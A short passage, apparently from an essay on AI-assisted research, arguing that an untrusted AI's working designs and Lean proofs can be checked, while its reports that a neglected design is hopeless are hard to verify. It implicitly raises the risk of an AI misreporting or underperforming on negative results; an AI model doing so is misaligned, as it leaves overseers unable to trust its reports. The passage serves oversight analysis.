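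The AI most able to rebuild a neglected design may also be one of the systems that nobody can check. People could still use it, because they can test a working design and check a proof in Lean without trusting its author. A report that a neglected design is hopeless is harder to check, because somebody would have to repeat the failed trials with enough patience and computing to give the design a fair chance, which is the work people mainly used AI to avoid.
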